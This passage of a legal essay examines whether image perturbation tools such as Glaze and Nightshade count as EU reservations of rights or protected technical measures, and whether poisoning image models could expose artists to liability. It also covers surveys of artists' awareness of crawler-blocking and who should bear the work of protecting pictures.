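The courts have so far focused on the form a refusal must take. A German photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, a non-profit that compiled a huge list of captioned web images, for copying one of his pictures. The agency displaying the picture had banned automated programs in its terms. In 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court decided for LAION under the research exception, but suggested that a refusal in ordinary language could be machine-readable, given how well software now reads text. The Higher Regional Court agreed with the result in December 2025, but was not satisfied that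 software in 2021, when LAION copied the picture, could have acted on such a refusal.

In a 2024 Dutch case, the publisher DPG Media had used robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages of a website to leave alone. The file named certain AI crawlers but not the defendant's, and the Amsterdam District Court did not accept it as a valid reservation of rights against the defendant. National rulings like this one depend on their facts and do not bind the rest of the EU.

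No court appears to have considered whether a perturbation counts as a reservation, but on its own it probably does not. Glaze and Nightshade are meant to make changes that viewers will not notice, and such changes are difficult to call an express statement. A perturbation also does not identify the person who made it. Someone who found one while scraping Maria's portrait could not tell whether it came from Jonas, who owns the copyright and can reserve it, or from the employer, who cannot.

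The best contrary argument is that software can in some sense read the perturbation, since LightShed can detect Nightshade. Nearly everyone who runs Nightshade does so because they do not want their work used for training. A company that runs such a detector, finds the pattern and trains on the picture anyway could hardly claim not to know that the owner might object. A future case may have to decide whether that knowledge makes up for the missing statement.

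Perturbations have a practical advantage over the accepted forms of reservation because they stay in the pixels through most copying. Jonas can put a valid reservation in the robots.txt file on his own website, but it does not apply to his employer's page or the social network, and crawlers may collect the portrait from either. A written notice in the file's metadata stays with the portrait until a platform strips it out. However, no court has yet recognised a perturbation as a reservation.

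An artist in the EU who wants both effects should therefore add an explicit reservation of rights. The drawback for Nightshade users is that a company that respects the reservation will never train on their poisoned images.

The US has no equivalent rule on reservations. Whether a company needs permission to train on a work depends largely on fair use, and an owner's objection does not decide that question.

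### Removing a perturbation

The US and the EU both have laws against breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Whether a perturbation counts as such a lock is unsettled, and the answer may differ between the US and the EU.

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids circumventing a measure that controls access to a work. Such a measure must require information or a process, applied with the owner's authority, to gain access, as a password does. The perturbation in a glazed painting does not easily fit this definition, because anyone with a browser can see the whole picture. The owner might argue that it denies access to a model, which receives distorted features, but that would stretch the usual meaning of access a long way.

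A second rule in the same section covers measures that protect the owner's rights, such as the right to make copies. It bans making or supplying tools for getting around these measures, but not the act of getting around them. A perturbation meant to prevent editing is more likely to qualify as such a measure than Glaze, because copyright includes control over adaptations of a picture but not over an artist's general style. The ban applies only to tools that are designed or marketed mainly for circumvention, or that have little other commercial use. An ordinary image model that happens to remove perturbations would be hard to fit within this definition. A program built only to remove them would be at greater risk.

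EU law gives owners a stronger case. The 2001 copyright directive protects technology designed to prevent or restrict uses that the rightholder has not authorised. Its examples include encryption, scrambling and "other transformation of the work". A perturbation is literally a transformation of the work meant to restrict unauthorised uses. The directive covers the act of circumvention if the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice read the definition of protected technology broadly but required the protection to be proportionate.

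The directive protects a measure only if it is "effective", which it defines as achieving its protective purpose. A defendant would point to the tests in which restoration or a single clean-up request removed most of the protection. That argument cannot be enough on its own, because every circumvention case involves a measure that someone got around. But a perturbation that never worked on the defendant's model, even before cleaning, would be a poor basis for a claim. Someone who weakened the perturbation by accident when resizing a picture should also avoid liability, since they would not have known it was there.

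Anti-circumvention rules protect copyright owners. If Maria added the perturbation to keep people from faking her face, and Jonas, the copyright owner, neither knew nor agreed, then the perturbation was not restricting uses of the picture on his behalf. The rules would therefore give her little help, and she would have to rely on her rights in her likeness and personal data.

### Could poisoning make an artist liable?

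Nightshade is meant to damage models, which sounds close to what computer crime laws forbid. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting information. Damage includes harm to the integrity of data or a program. EU countries must punish people who intentionally damage computer data "without right", at least in cases that are not minor.

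A prosecutor could argue that a model is a program, that poisoned pictures impair it, and that the artist intended this. The artist has good replies. She posted her own work on her own page and sent nothing to the company, which scraped it. If she had also reserved the work against AI training, the company had no permission to use it for that purpose. The prosecutor would also struggle to prove that her pictures did the damage, because the model may have learned from thousands of pictures of the same subject.

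The artist's position is probably strong in that situation. As with perturbations as reservations, though, no court seems to have tested it.

Her case for poisoning her pictures is weaker if she has agreed to the training. If she uploads poisoned pictures to a platform whose terms let it train on them, or sells them to a company as training data, the platform or company has permission to use them, and she has knowingly supplied something defective. She might be in breach of contract, and if she sold the pictures she could also face a claim for misrepresentation. Terms that forbid users to interfere with the service would add to the risk, even if she never read them.

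Nightshade depends on organised campaigns, which are another grey area because the public messages that coordinate them would make an intention to damage models much easier to prove. Glaze carries less risk in all these situations because its purpose is to make imitations of one artist fail, and any wider damage to a model is incidental.

### What artists know and use

Most of the legal options work only if artists know about them and can use them. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at UC San Diego and the University of Chicago, studied both conditions by surveying 203 professional artists and examining the websites of more than 1,100.

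About 80% of those surveyed had tried to keep their work out of AI training, and about two thirds had used Glaze. Around 60% had cut back on what they shared online, and about half posted only low-resolution copies. Almost all (96%) wanted a tool that deters AI crawlers, but about 60% were unfamiliar with robots.txt, which deters crawlers that obey it.

Many artists could not have edited the file even if they had known about it, because more than three quarters of the websites were on hosting services that do not let customers change it. Squarespace offered a simple switch for blocking AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists who used the service had turned it on. Crawlers can also ignore the file. In the researchers' tests, most large companies' crawlers obeyed it, but ByteDance's Bytespider did not.

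With 203 participants, sampling error alone could move the Glaze figure by six or seven percentage points, but the choice of participants matters more. Two of the researchers, Shan and Zhao, helped to create Glaze, and artists who answer a survey about AI crawlers are likely to be more worried than most. Two thirds is therefore too high an estimate for artists in general. The same bias makes the lack of awareness more convincing, because if most of these artists had not heard of robots.txt, awareness is probably even lower among other artists.

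The larger survey in the 2023 Glaze paper predates the tool's release, so it measured artists' willingness to post altered pictures, not their use of the tool. Neither survey covers people like Maria, who are not artists and have no professional reason to follow these tools. They are probably far less aware of them.

### Who has to act

Critics object that protective tools put the work on the people at risk. Maria did not create the risk, yet she is expected to learn about perturbations, choose a tool and run it on every photo. The surveys show that even motivated professionals miss simple steps. People with old computers, little time or many photos are worse off, as are those who learn of the danger only after somebody has made a fake.

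The objection to making perturbations the main defence is fair, but it doesn't help Maria decide what to do tonight if the law in her country is still a bill and the platform has no safeguards. The alternatives are also demanding. She has to find a picture before she can report it, and the NO FAKES Act might then require a lawsuit within two weeks.

Someone better placed can protect the pictures for her. An employer with 2,000 staff portraits, for example, could protect them all before posting. At the speeds in published tests, this would take less than five hours with the faster version of PhotoGuard on a fast graphics card, and 500 hours with MIRAGE on a data-centre card. The employer chose to publish the pictures and gains from them, so it has more reason to take on this work than the people in them. It should still tell them, since some may not want software to misread their faces.

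Another objection is that protection could make leaving a picture unprotected look like consent. Once perturbations are common, a company might say that anyone who minded would have used one.

For artwork in the EU, something like this has already happened. Article 4 allows mining where there is no valid reservation, even if the artist objects or has never heard of the rule. The evidence on awareness shows that an artist's silence is a poor sign of consent. Suppose that 96% of artists using Squarespace want to deter AI crawlers, as in the survey, and that the 17% who turned on the switch are all among them. Then 79 of every 83 artists who left it off, or about 95%, would still object to the crawlers. This is only a rough illustration because the two figures come from different groups, but the conclusion would hold even if either figure were far off.

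The consent rules for likeness and personal data are better. The Danish draft requires a clear act of consent, and the GDPR does not treat silence as consent either. The weakness is that the GDPR also allows companies to use data on other legal grounds. In the Meta case, the company did not need to claim that users had agreed, only that its interest was legitimate and that they could object. Maria would have had to find out about the training and send Meta an objection, possibly for a post that her employer had made, because a perturbation is not the kind of objection that Meta's form collected.

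Lawmakers could prevent the inference by stating that the absence of technical protection is never evidence of permission. Developers of protective tools could say the same in their guides. That would not change Article 4, but it would keep such protection voluntary.

Finally, the law can make exceptions for certain users, but a perturbation affects everyone who uses the picture. It may disrupt a stalker's edit, a retouch that Maria has asked for, or software that describes photos to blind readers. It would also hinder a satirist whom the Danish bill would allow to imitate a politician, and a researcher whose right to mine pictures no owner can take away.

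The usual answer is to keep a clean original. Whoever holds it can give it to a retoucher or a licensed company, so the perturbation on the public version is meant to hinder only people without access to the original. This doesn't help satirists or blind readers, who do not ask permission, although the employer could write a description of the portrait for blind readers. If Jonas protected Maria's portrait before delivering it, he may hold the only clean file, and she may need his permission to use her own face if she later wants an AI-made version of herself for a conference she cannot attend.
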